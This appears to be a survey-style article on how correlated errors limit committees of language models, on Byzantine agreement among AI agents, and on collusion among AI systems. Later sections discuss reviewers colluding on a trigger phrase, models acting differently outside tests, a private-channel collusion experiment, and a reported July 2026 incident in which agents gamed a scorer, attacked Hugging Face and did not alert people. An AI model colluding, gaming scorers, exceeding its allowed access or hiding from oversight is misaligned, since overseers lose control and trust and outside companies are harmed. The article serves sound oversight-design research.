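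Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy with a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. For two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or about 0.81. If the two actually agree on 88% of questions, their similarity is about 0.36. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would. The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its final answer.

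Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models were more alike. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after controlling for company, architecture and size.

Evidence from newer models is consistent with this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. On 400 pairs of answers, the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models. The cause is unclear, but the test may be partly responsible, because accurate models will all appear to fail together wherever the answer key is wrong.

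### Predicting which models fail together

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different companies makes their errors more independent. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, shared more errors. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images, and found an average error correlation of 0.67 within families of related models and 0.53 between families. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, however, the correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. The strongest models in the Colombian study also gave similar answers, regardless of who made them.

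Tieman and Markou looked for a better predictor in how models write. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, and compressed pairs of answers with a program that exploits repeated patterns. If two answers compressed together take up little more space than one compressed alone, they share many patterns. They then shuffled the characters, measured the similarity that remained, and subtracted it, which left the similarity in how the text was put together.

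Models that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks tested. The correlation was modest, at −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and differences in meaning. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared wrong answers. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way makes a committee more accurate.

### Effective committee size

A standard formula converts correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones. Score each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0, and let r be the average correlation between two models' scores. A committee of n models then has an effective size of

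n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective size is n when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. As n grows, it approaches 1/r. With r = 0.1, ten models are equivalent to about 5.3 independent voters, 100 to 9.2, and 1,000 to 9.9. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the formula to work on juries by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992.

In measured committees of language models, correlated errors make the group worth far fewer independent judges than it has members. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving five open-weight models two prompts each. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together were worth 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, little better than their average individual accuracy of 92%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the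 Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors in different small models' numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

Ignoring the correlation can make a comparison between two AI systems look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare the systems on 100 examples, an analyst might treat the result as 1,000 independent votes. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 examples and tested each set twice, first treating every vote as independent and then accounting for the correlation. For one type of question, 28% of the sets showed a statistically significant difference only in the first test.

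Effective size describes how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question. It doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose every model is right 80% of the time on average, in one of two ways:

| How accuracy varies | r | Effective size of a very large committee | Errors by its majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on half the questions, 61% on the other half | 0.23 | 4.4 | Almost none |
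| 86% on nine tenths of the questions, 23% on the rest | 0.23 | 4.4 | 10% |

In the second row, a tenth of the questions are ones that most models get wrong, and adding voters cannot help on those. Eckhardt and Lee found the same for program versions, and Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that a majority vote among very many voters is wrong only on questions of this kind.

### The error floor

Estimating how many such questions there are requires a model of how difficulty varies. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, assume that each language model has a hidden score on each question and errs when the score crosses a cut-off. Part of the score is common to all the models and part is specific to each, and both parts are normally distributed. The common part accounts for a fraction ρ (rho) of the score's variance, and ρ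 is also the correlation between any two models' scores.

If each model is right with probability p, greater than one half, even an infinitely large majority errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84. Dividing by √0.6, or 0.77, gives 1.09, and Φ(−1.09) is about 0.14. The majority therefore errs about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model.

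| Number of models, each right 80% of the time | Majority errs if errors are independent | Majority errs if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 6% | 16% |
| No limit | 0% | 14% |

Half of the possible gain comes from the first two extra models.

The correlation between actual errors, r, is easy to confuse with the correlation between hidden scores, ρ, and Aksu uses one symbol for both. Of the two, r is smaller, because two models with similar scores can still fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. With p = 0.8, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.37, which gives a very large committee an effective size of about 2.7. Mistakenly using ρ in the formula for effective size would give 1.7.

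Li and Hai measured ρ with 28 models on four tasks: checking facts, checking solutions to maths problems, reviewing code, and telling true statements from common misconceptions. Each model voted on every item four times, giving 174,384 votes. For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. For repeated samples from the same model, the median ρ was 1.00, and a vote among three samples was hardly better than a single sample.

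In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) proved that under the same assumptions, with equally accurate and equally correlated models, even the best possible rule that uses only the votes has the same floor. They estimated an average ρ of 0.55 for medical questions and 0.90 for judging whether film reviews were positive.

The formula applies to yes-or-no decisions. When a question has many possible answers, the wrong answers may be scattered among them. If a model solves a maths problem correctly 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the correct answer will almost certainly be the most common one in a large sample. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* explains that this scatter lets voting succeed despite substantial correlation. Voting fails when the model gives one particular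 wrong answer more often than the correct one.

### Setting the voting threshold by cost

A simple majority is often the wrong threshold when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose five models review changes to a program, and each approves 80% of good changes and 25% of bad ones. For simplicity, assume their errors are independent.

| Approvals required | Good changes rejected | Bad changes accepted |
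|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 36.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 10.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 1.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% |

Li and Hai compare thresholds by their expected loss,

share of good changes rejected + w × share of bad changes accepted.

The weight w is the probability that a change is bad times the loss from accepting a bad one, divided by the probability that it is good times the loss from rejecting a good one. If w is 1, requiring three approvals gives the lowest loss. If w is 4, requiring four gives the lowest loss, 0.33 compared with 0.47 for a majority.

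Li and Hai tested this approach by estimating the models' accuracy and correlations from half the items in each task and measuring the losses on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold by cost, as if the errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50, and accounting for correlations reduced it further to 50.77. The total reduction was 15.7%, about 82% of which came from considering costs.

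Developers should therefore work out how harmful each kind of mistake is before they build a detailed model of how errors are correlated. Still, including the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. They matter most to a developer who relies on unanimous approval, which can be weaker evidence than it seems if models' errors are more strongly correlated on bad changes than on good ones. All these results come from test items similar to those used for the estimates, so a developer with a different task would need labelled examples of that task.

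### When a committee is worth having

Voting is useful when nobody knows which model is best. In the Colombian study, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so a model chosen at random would probably have done worse. As with generated programs, that advantage disappears once tests with known answers can identify the best model.

The same tests can also help choose a better committee. Turkmen and colleagues selected models one at a time by how much new information each added. On medical questions, their best committee of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the most accurate models. This was less than one percentage point better than the best single model, which erred about 17% of the time. Choosing models mainly for how much they differed did worse because it brought in weak models.

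Weak models are sometimes worth including. Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to a committee of six leading ones, which doubled the committee's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. On general questions, accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three-model committee still did better, at 93.3%. On a safety dataset, where the leading models were barely better than the others, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.3%, the highest of any committee tested.

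Bugaud improved on voting by training a small program to choose among the models' answers. The program's inputs included how many models and model families supported each answer and how accurate those models usually were. On one set of image questions, the program scored 66.5%, compared with 64.3% for the best single model and 64.0% for a vote weighted by accuracy.

Agreement can also show which questions need more computing time. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that sampling a model only until its answers settled took 60% fewer samples, with no loss of accuracy. But agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct. When GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. Asking another company's model may not reveal the mistake. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the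 same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions that both got wrong.

### When a different check helps more

The error floor limits what votes can achieve, but a check can bring in evidence that the votes lack. Aksu describes the effect in terms of odds. If a check's mistakes are independent of the original model's, passing it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

(probability that a right answer passes) / (probability that a wrong answer passes).

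An answer that is right with probability 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. Suppose a check passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Passing the check multiplies the odds by 9, to 36 to 1, so an answer that passes is right about 97% of the time. A majority vote among infinitely many voters with ρ = 0.6 would be right only 86% of the time. However, 26% of answers fail the check and need another attempt or a person's attention.

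Suppose the check is a second language model that shares many of the first model's misconceptions and so passes 60% of that model's wrong answers. The ratio falls to 1.5, and an answer that passes is right about 86% of the time, which is no better than the infinite majority.

A language model that judges other models can overrate those that resemble it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, wrong answers counted as correct whenever the marking model had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

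Another model therefore helps most when it makes different mistakes. Where models share a misconception, a check that doesn't depend on what they learned in training is better, such as running a program, verifying a proof by computer or looking up the relevant law. Manrique and colleagues likewise recommend basing legal answers on authoritative sources rather than on consensus among models. Aksu proves that no series of checks on the same evidence can beat the best single decision based on it, so repeating such checks soon stops helping. Even running a program may miss a shared mistake if a model wrote the tests and left out the same case the programmer forgot.

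## Byzantine agreement among AI agents

A single trusted program can easily count the votes of several AI models. But if the models run on separate machines that have to act together, a faulty one can send "approve" to some machines and "reject" to others. To guard against such faults, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) proposed treating AI models as possibly Byzantine components in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*. To tolerate f faulty models, a system that makes critical decisions would contain 3f + 1 models, which they call modules, and would act only when a quorum of them agreed.

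Every module receives the same input. One of them, the leader, proposes an action, and the others check it and exchange messages in the three phases of PBFT. If 2f + 1 modules support the proposal, the system carries it out. Otherwise another module becomes leader. The modules run in isolation, so a faulty one can affect the outcome only through its vote. They should also differ in design, training data and, ideally, supplier, because the guarantee fails if one flaw affects more than f of them.

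Having modules check the proposal goes beyond PBFT. Replicas of a file system do not evaluate whether a request is wise. The correct replicas also all get the same result, whereas two good AI models may propose different actions or word the same action differently. One remedy deVadoss and Artzt suggest is to vote on a short list of options, such as "brake", "continue" and "swerve left" for a self-driving car.

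In one of the proposal's examples, four of a car's five modules classify an object as a plastic bag, and the fifth classifies it as a person. The majority prevails, so the car drives on. This is the right outcome if the fifth module is mistaken, but the votes would be the same if the other four had missed a person. The proposal, which includes no experiments, acknowledges that modules with a shared bias could "consistently agree on a bad decision".

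### Ordinary code can run the protocol

A designer can use ordinary code to exchange messages, check signatures and count votes, while each model only supplies a verdict. The proofs in the earlier sections then apply, because they are about the code and hold for any verdicts the models supply.

In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) describe a system of this general kind that they built for managing cloud servers, although it relies on a trusted machine to carry out decisions. An AI agent proposes a change, such as a new firewall rule, and attaches its evidence. Ordinary code selects a panel of other models, each of which examines the proposal in a sandbox and returns a signed vote. The code requires a mix of model families and sets the approval threshold according to the risk. It treats models from the same family as tending to fail together unless there is evidence to the contrary.

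In tests, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model. These rates exclude ambiguous scenarios. The median check took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk level.

### When the models negotiate

Alternatively, the models can talk in ordinary language until they agree. No theorem covers this design, because a proof has to specify what a correct component does with every message it receives, and nobody can specify that for a language model.

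*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested negotiation with a game in which no answer is better than another. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent sends all the others a number and a written justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeed if all the honest ones hold the same number and one of them started with it.

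Byzantine agents could lie, but they had to send the same message to everyone. This ban on equivocation removes the main difficulty of the generals problem. When all the agents are honest, a few lines of ordinary code could succeed every time by having each agent announce its starting number and then adopt the smallest number announced.

Without Byzantine agents, the language models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Most failures were liveness failures, in which the agents ran out of time. Adding one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones reduced success further, again mainly by preventing the group from finishing.

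Both models were small. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.8% of runs and Qwen3-14B in 67.4%. The larger model succeeded in 75.4% of runs when it was told that every agent was honest, but in 59.1% when it was told that some might be malicious, although none were.

Wording had an even larger effect in the four-player game in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026). Payoffs were highest when all four players cooperated, but each player could see messages from only two of the others. All four cooperated in every round when the instructions mentioned neither this limit nor the number of players, but in only 5% of rounds when the instructions explained the limit.

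Ordinary code can help even when models choose the numbers. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) describes a similar game with 15 honest agents using Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. With two Byzantine agents, well within the 3f + 1 limit, the honest agents agreed in zero to eight of ten trials, depending on how random the model's output was. When a program removed the two highest and two lowest numbers before each agent saw the list, they agreed in all ten trials at every level of randomness. The Byzantine agents proposed extreme numbers, which made them easier to filter out. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could evade the filter by staying within the honest agents' range.

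Code can also settle cases of near-agreement. In one run of *Silo-Bench* (2026), 49 of 50 agents submitted 619 and one submitted 631. The run fails if every agent must give the same answer, but a program that counts votes would accept 619.

### Stronger models agree more often

On a consensus task in *AgentsNet* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.00, while Llama 4 Scout scored 0.67. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that stronger models also agree in larger groups. In their experiment, agents chose between two meaningless options, A and B, and one agent at a time was shown what all the others had chosen. The instructions didn't tell the agents to agree, but most models tended to follow the majority.

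Let m be the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B. An agent then chooses A with a probability of about

½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% of the group favours A, m is 0.2, and the next agent chooses A with probability 0.69 when β is 2 and 0.80 when β is 3.5.

Reaching full agreement among N agents in a reasonable time requires a β of about (ln N)/2, which is 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β falls as the group grows, which limits how large a group can agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

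In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) gave the agents conflicting interests. Thirty-six agents had to settle on red or blue, and each could see only its neighbours' choices. Each agent earned £0.20 if they all chose its preferred colour, £0.15 if they all chose the other, and nothing if they disagreed. Groups running GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 129 of 180 games. In the same six set-ups, six older open models agreed in 2 of 1,080 games.

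Even GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 30 games on a network of nine tightly linked groups of four when the agents couldn't send messages. Following the majority can trap such a network because each group settles on a colour, and its members then see mostly that colour around them. When neighbours could exchange messages, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 games. Neither Jones and colleagues nor De Marzo and colleagues included Byzantine agents, so these results do not show how well stronger models would withstand sabotage.

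### Scoring and filtering answers

If agents vote for any proposal that is better than their own answer, a mediocre proposal from the leader can win. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) avoid this by removing the leader. Several worker models answer a question separately, and evaluator models score every answer on five criteria, such as logical consistency. Ordinary code combines the scores using the geometric median, as some servers do with gradients, and picks the answer with the highest combined score. The design assumes a known bound on message delay and an honest majority in each group.

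This method answered 71 of 100 exam questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two simulated systems with leaders. In a test on one question with eight honest evaluators, it withstood six colluding evaluators but chose a Byzantine worker's answer when there were seven. Honest evaluators also made mistakes. On the same question, with only one Byzantine evaluator, a wrong answer received a combined score of 83 and a correct one received 56.

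Another method, from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, gives more weight to confident agents. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* that a Byzantine agent can claim to be certain. In their alternative, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers among those that score below its own, then revises its answer in light of the rest. They assume that the question has a definite answer, that no non-Byzantine agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours, and that the network stays connected after agents discard answers. In practice, the agents must also be able to recognise a good answer.

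Lee and colleagues tested both methods on contest mathematics with four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three Byzantine agents that claimed full confidence. After six rounds, the majority of the honest agents was right on 93.3% of problems with the new method and 10.0% with confidence weighting. But the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had solved every problem before exchanging any messages, so discussion could only lower accuracy in this test. A single vote among all seven agents at the start would have been right every time.

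Weaker models did benefit. On another set of problems, Qwen3-4B agents improved from 68% to about 71%, and a smaller model working with them from about 43% to between 55% and 60%. Six rounds among seven agents take 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a single vote.

### A perfect protocol and a bad patch

Suppose four agents review changes to an online shop's software, and the system tolerates one Byzantine fault. A patch lets customers download an invoice by entering its number. It checks that the customer is logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that customer. Agents A, B and C share a blind spot for this kind of mistake and approve the patch, while D rejects it. Ordinary code then runs the protocol:

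1. Each machine signs its agent's verdict and sends it to the other three.
2. A's machine, the leader, proposes "approve" and attaches the three signed approvals.
3. All four machines check the signatures, then prepare and commit the decision. D's machine does so too, because the protocol asks it to confirm the vote, not to judge the patch.
4. Every machine records the same approval and installs the patch.

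No machine has crashed, lied or equivocated, and all four agree. The next day, a customer changes one digit and downloads a stranger's invoice.

Byzantine agreement requires correct components to reach the same decision and, if they all start with the same value, to choose that value. Neither condition requires the value to be right. If D had shared the blind spot, the second condition would have required the protocol to approve the patch. He and Yu likewise write that conventional consensus guarantees "consistent replication, not semantic safety". If an agent proposes deleting the only usable backups, the protocol will carry out the deletion on every machine.

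Suppose each of the four agents approves 10% of bad patches. At least three of them will approve a bad patch 0.37% of the time if their mistakes are independent. That rises to 10% if they all miss the same flaws, even though the protocol works equally well in both cases.

Even models of very different ability can fail in the same way. In the simulated defence game of *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), intruders disguised as birds fooled both a cheap model and a near-frontier one unless the instructions warned about disguises.

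In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in their own protocol, which issues a signed certificate for a group's verdict. Ten agents, two of them Byzantine, judged whether evidence supported a climate claim. Five honest agents said the evidence was insufficient and three said it supported the claim. The Byzantine agents joined the three, which tied the vote, and the published tie-break rule favoured "support".

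The certificate was valid and every machine would have recorded the same result, but the verdict was wrong according to both the honest majority and the dataset. The protocol required only five signatures out of ten, so two groups of signers might not overlap, whereas PBFT's quorums always do. Xu and colleagues now reject ties. They also prove that a verdict that wins by more than f votes must be the most common one among the honest agents, though it may still be wrong.

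Agents that see one another's verdicts before giving their own may agree only because they follow the majority. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo describes later work in which groups of individually aligned agents settled into misaligned states through conformity alone. Collecting every verdict before revealing any prevents this copying, but it does not remove blind spots the agents already share.

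### What counts as a correct agent

The patch example has different faulty agents depending on what "correct" means:

| A correct agent is one that | Faulty agents | What the protocol guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the protocol | None | All four machines record the same decision |
| Follows the protocol and judges the patch rightly | A, B and C | Nothing, because the limit is one fault |
| Gives the same verdict as the majority | D | The other three can outvote D |

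For a flight computer, these definitions usually coincide, because the specification determines the right output for each input. No specification determines whether a patch is safe. Code can check whether an agent's messages follow the protocol, but this doesn't test the agent's judgement.

Lee and colleagues count an agent as Byzantine if it answers wrongly, even when it follows the protocol. The same agent can then be correct on one patch and Byzantine on the next, so f must be at least the number of agents that might be wrong about any single patch. Even if four agents err independently, each on 10% of bad patches, the number of wrong agents exceeds a limit of f = 1 on about 5% of those patches.

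Treating disagreement as a fault can make the system worse. DeVadoss and Artzt propose a supervisor that can restart or replace a module that often departs from the consensus. This would remove a broken module, but it could also remove D, the only agent that noticed the flaw. Sometimes neither side is at fault, as when two careful reviewers reasonably disagree about a patch that fixes a rare crash but slows down every page.

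Developers can make part of the task exact by writing tests. A test that tries to download another customer's invoice would have caught this flaw without a vote, but somebody has to think of it. Developers can also give dissent more weight, as He and Yu do by letting certain validators, such as a security reviewer, veto a change. If one rejection sends a patch to a person, D's objection stops the bad patch, but a single faulty agent can hold up every patch.

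## What redundancy can do against coordinated AI systems

A Byzantine agreement protocol still works if its faulty components collude, as long as there are no more than f of them. A trusted program that counts votes has a similar guarantee, but neither can limit how many components collude.

A developer who chooses AI models that rarely fail together doesn't need such a limit, but has to rely on tests. Tests can reveal a blind spot, because a model with one fails on the same kinds of input in a test as anywhere else, but they may not reveal a model that chooses when to misbehave.

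Suppose two of three AI reviewers approve any bad patch that contains a certain phrase, each counting on the other's vote, and the phrase appears in one patch in a million. A test on 10,000 patches has about a 1% chance of including the phrase, and raising that chance to 99% would take about 4.6 million patches. Even a test that large would underestimate the failure rate if an attacker knows the phrase and can put it in every patch. If the two reviewers can recognise a test and misbehave only outside tests, testing will not expose them.

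### Copies of one model

Protection against collusion therefore depends on f, the assumed maximum number of faulty components, which is hard to justify for AI models. Copies of a model have the same parameters, so they share any tendency to misbehave in a particular situation. When that situation arises, the number of faulty components can go from 0 to n at once, so adding more copies does not help, as with any shared defect.

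A fail-prone system lists the sets of components that may fail together, and all copies of one model belong in the same set. Reaching agreement despite the misbehaviour of any one model therefore takes at least four different models, just as it took four operating systems. With a trusted vote counter, three are enough. A designer can't rely on copies of a model to act differently, even though they may have different instructions and their output is partly random.

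Different models may also belong in one set if they learned from much the same text, if one trained on the other's answers, or if a developer gave both the same flawed training. If two of the four models are linked in this way, three sets cover the whole group and no protocol can guarantee agreement.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, warn that agents built on one underlying model are more likely to settle on the same Schelling point, a choice that several parties make without communicating because each expects the others to find it obvious. The earlier figures do not measure this risk, because they only count how often models give the same wrong answer.

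### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among systems far more capable than people. He considers systems that answer questions, and allows that any of them might answer deceptively in pursuit of a hidden goal. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested system. His answer is a set of conditions that designers can choose:

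| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Ask several systems for competing answers |
| A plan that survives defectors | A plan that one defector can ruin | Employ many critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Reward critics for finding faults in the proposers' work |
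| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | Connect only the systems that need to exchange information |
| Repeated dealings in view of one another | Single decisions, mostly out of view | Use fixed models that start afresh on each problem |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Ignorance of the situation | Train each system only on what its task requires |

Much of the argument for redundancy depends on the chance that a critic will defect and expose a deceptive answer. Suppose each critic has a 20% chance of doing so, independently of the others. A deceptive answer then gets past ten critics 11% of the time and past twenty only 1% of the time. But if the critics are copies that all decide alike, it gets through 80% of the time, however many there are. Adding critics also raises more false alarms. If each independently objects to 2% of good answers, at least one of twenty critics will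 object to about a third of good answers.

Drexler's argument therefore holds only if critics' decisions to defect are at least partly independent. Tests cannot establish this for systems that may behave differently outside tests. However, he claims only that suitable arrangements exist, so an example of agents colluding counts against his claim only if the agents worked under the conditions he recommends.

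### Coordination without an open channel

Critics object that very capable systems could coordinate without exchanging messages. Each could work out how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same.

Suppose two systems each know that the other has sabotaged a task. If both keep quiet, each gains 10. If only one reports, it gains 12 and the other gets nothing. If both report, each gains 2. A system that treats the other's choice as fixed does better by reporting, whatever the other does.

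But suppose each system expects the other to make the same choice with probability s. Keeping quiet is then worth 10s and reporting is worth 2s + 12(1 − s), so a system keeps quiet if s is above 0.6. Raising the reward for a lone report from 12 to 30 raises that threshold to about 0.79. For exact copies in identical situations, s is 1, and they keep quiet however large the reward for a lone report is. To change that, the designer would have to give each system more than 10 when both report.

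A system can't confidently predict how other systems will act if it doesn't know which of them will check its work or what instructions they have. Keeping language models uninformed is harder because they learn a great deal about one another from public text.

Another reply is to give the systems opposed goals, but unless those goals are exactly opposed, the systems would still have something to gain from cooperating. For example, both may prefer cooperating to being shut down. Current training methods do not control a model's goals precisely enough to rule this out. An intermediate view, which seems reasonable, is that collusion is unlikely in a large and carefully varied group but likely between two highly capable systems that have only each other to deal with.

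Designers can also limit what AI systems could achieve by coordinating. If the systems only suggest where a mathematical search should look next, and ordinary software checks every result, bad suggestions can slow the search but cannot make it return a wrong answer.

### An experiment with private channels

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models collude when they get the chance. In one setting, agents acting for software engineers divide up a list of tasks, and the team scores well if they finish many tasks at low cost. In the control runs, the agents shared one public channel. In the other runs, two agents chosen at random could also write to each other privately. Their instructions did not mention collusion or treat the private channel as special.

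The researchers measured collusion in the agents' actions and messages. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. If each of the other agents could have earned 4 more points and each partner could have earned 1 more, the advantage is 3. A language model also scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

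Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models on ten random set-ups each, and compared the results with the control runs:

| | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pairs gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

About half the models would show some increase even if the private channel had no effect, so 11 of 19 is close to chance. The average advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), which shows no clear effect on actions. The average collusion score rose by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71), so the channel changed what the agents wrote more reliably than what they did. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then choose ordinary actions.

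Some of the private talk may have been harmless. In one example, an agent told its partner which task it was taking and suggested the partner pick another, to avoid duplicating work. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of secrecy.

One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a significant rise in advantage when the researchers ran it on 50 set-ups. They had picked it because its first result was high, so they treat the finding as exploratory. Larger models tended to collude less in their actions than smaller ones. Most teams consisted of copies of one model, so the results provide little evidence about the mixed groups Drexler recommends.

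The researchers also told some agents in a simulated hospital to collude. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. A threshold such as f gives every component equal weight, so it can understate what a few well-placed components can do.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a specified software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found one another and attacked an outside company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reconstructs the events from the transcripts of about 1,300 agents.

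The agents installed software through a shared package repository that wasn't designed to isolate its users from one another. An agent could create folders there, and others could read their names. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used a folder name to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

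Perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible, so many agents were looking for ways to deceive the scoring program. They had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. On 11 July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. They ran their own code on the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in.

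About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense alone, which METR suggests may be because similar models were doing similar tasks. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, so sharing a model did not make every copy misbehave at once. Nearly all of those involved acted together once they had a way to communicate and a common problem.

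Hardly any agents defected. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. METR found only three to six that considered alerting people, and none that did. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would was about 6 in a million. So either each agent's chance was much lower than 1%, or the agents' choices were linked. Some agents saw no way to report what they had found.

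None of this refutes Drexler, because the agents were similar, communicated freely and worked together for days. But it shows that a designer who relies on isolation has to check that the agents are in fact isolated. Agents had used the repository to communicate in June. After an outage and a security investigation, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages but left the channel open. Agents rediscovered it two days later. They also left messages elsewhere in the repository and passed files through outside services, so closing the main board would not have isolated them. In a redundant system, a shared service like this is a common cause of failure, like a shared power supply.

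After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, which is a standard defence against Byzantine faults. At least 19 posted public keys.

METR's account has a weakness that bears on redundancy. Its investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They found no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule that out.

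### Remedies from human institutions

Idowu and colleagues survey how regulators fight price-fixing and bid-rigging, and adapt their methods to AI agents. The methods support different assumptions.

Separating oversight from operation supports the assumption that the checker is not one of the colluding agents. For example, Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team tuning the agents should not set the thresholds for detecting collusion. The separation should extend to the models, because a worker and a checker that are copies of one model may share a fault even if different staff run them on different machines.

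Mixing models supports the assumption that no single cause affects more than f components. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and colleagues in which using more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models. Moving agents between groups also makes it harder for them to develop an understanding with each other, but it can weaken defences that depend on an agent's history, such as worker momentum.

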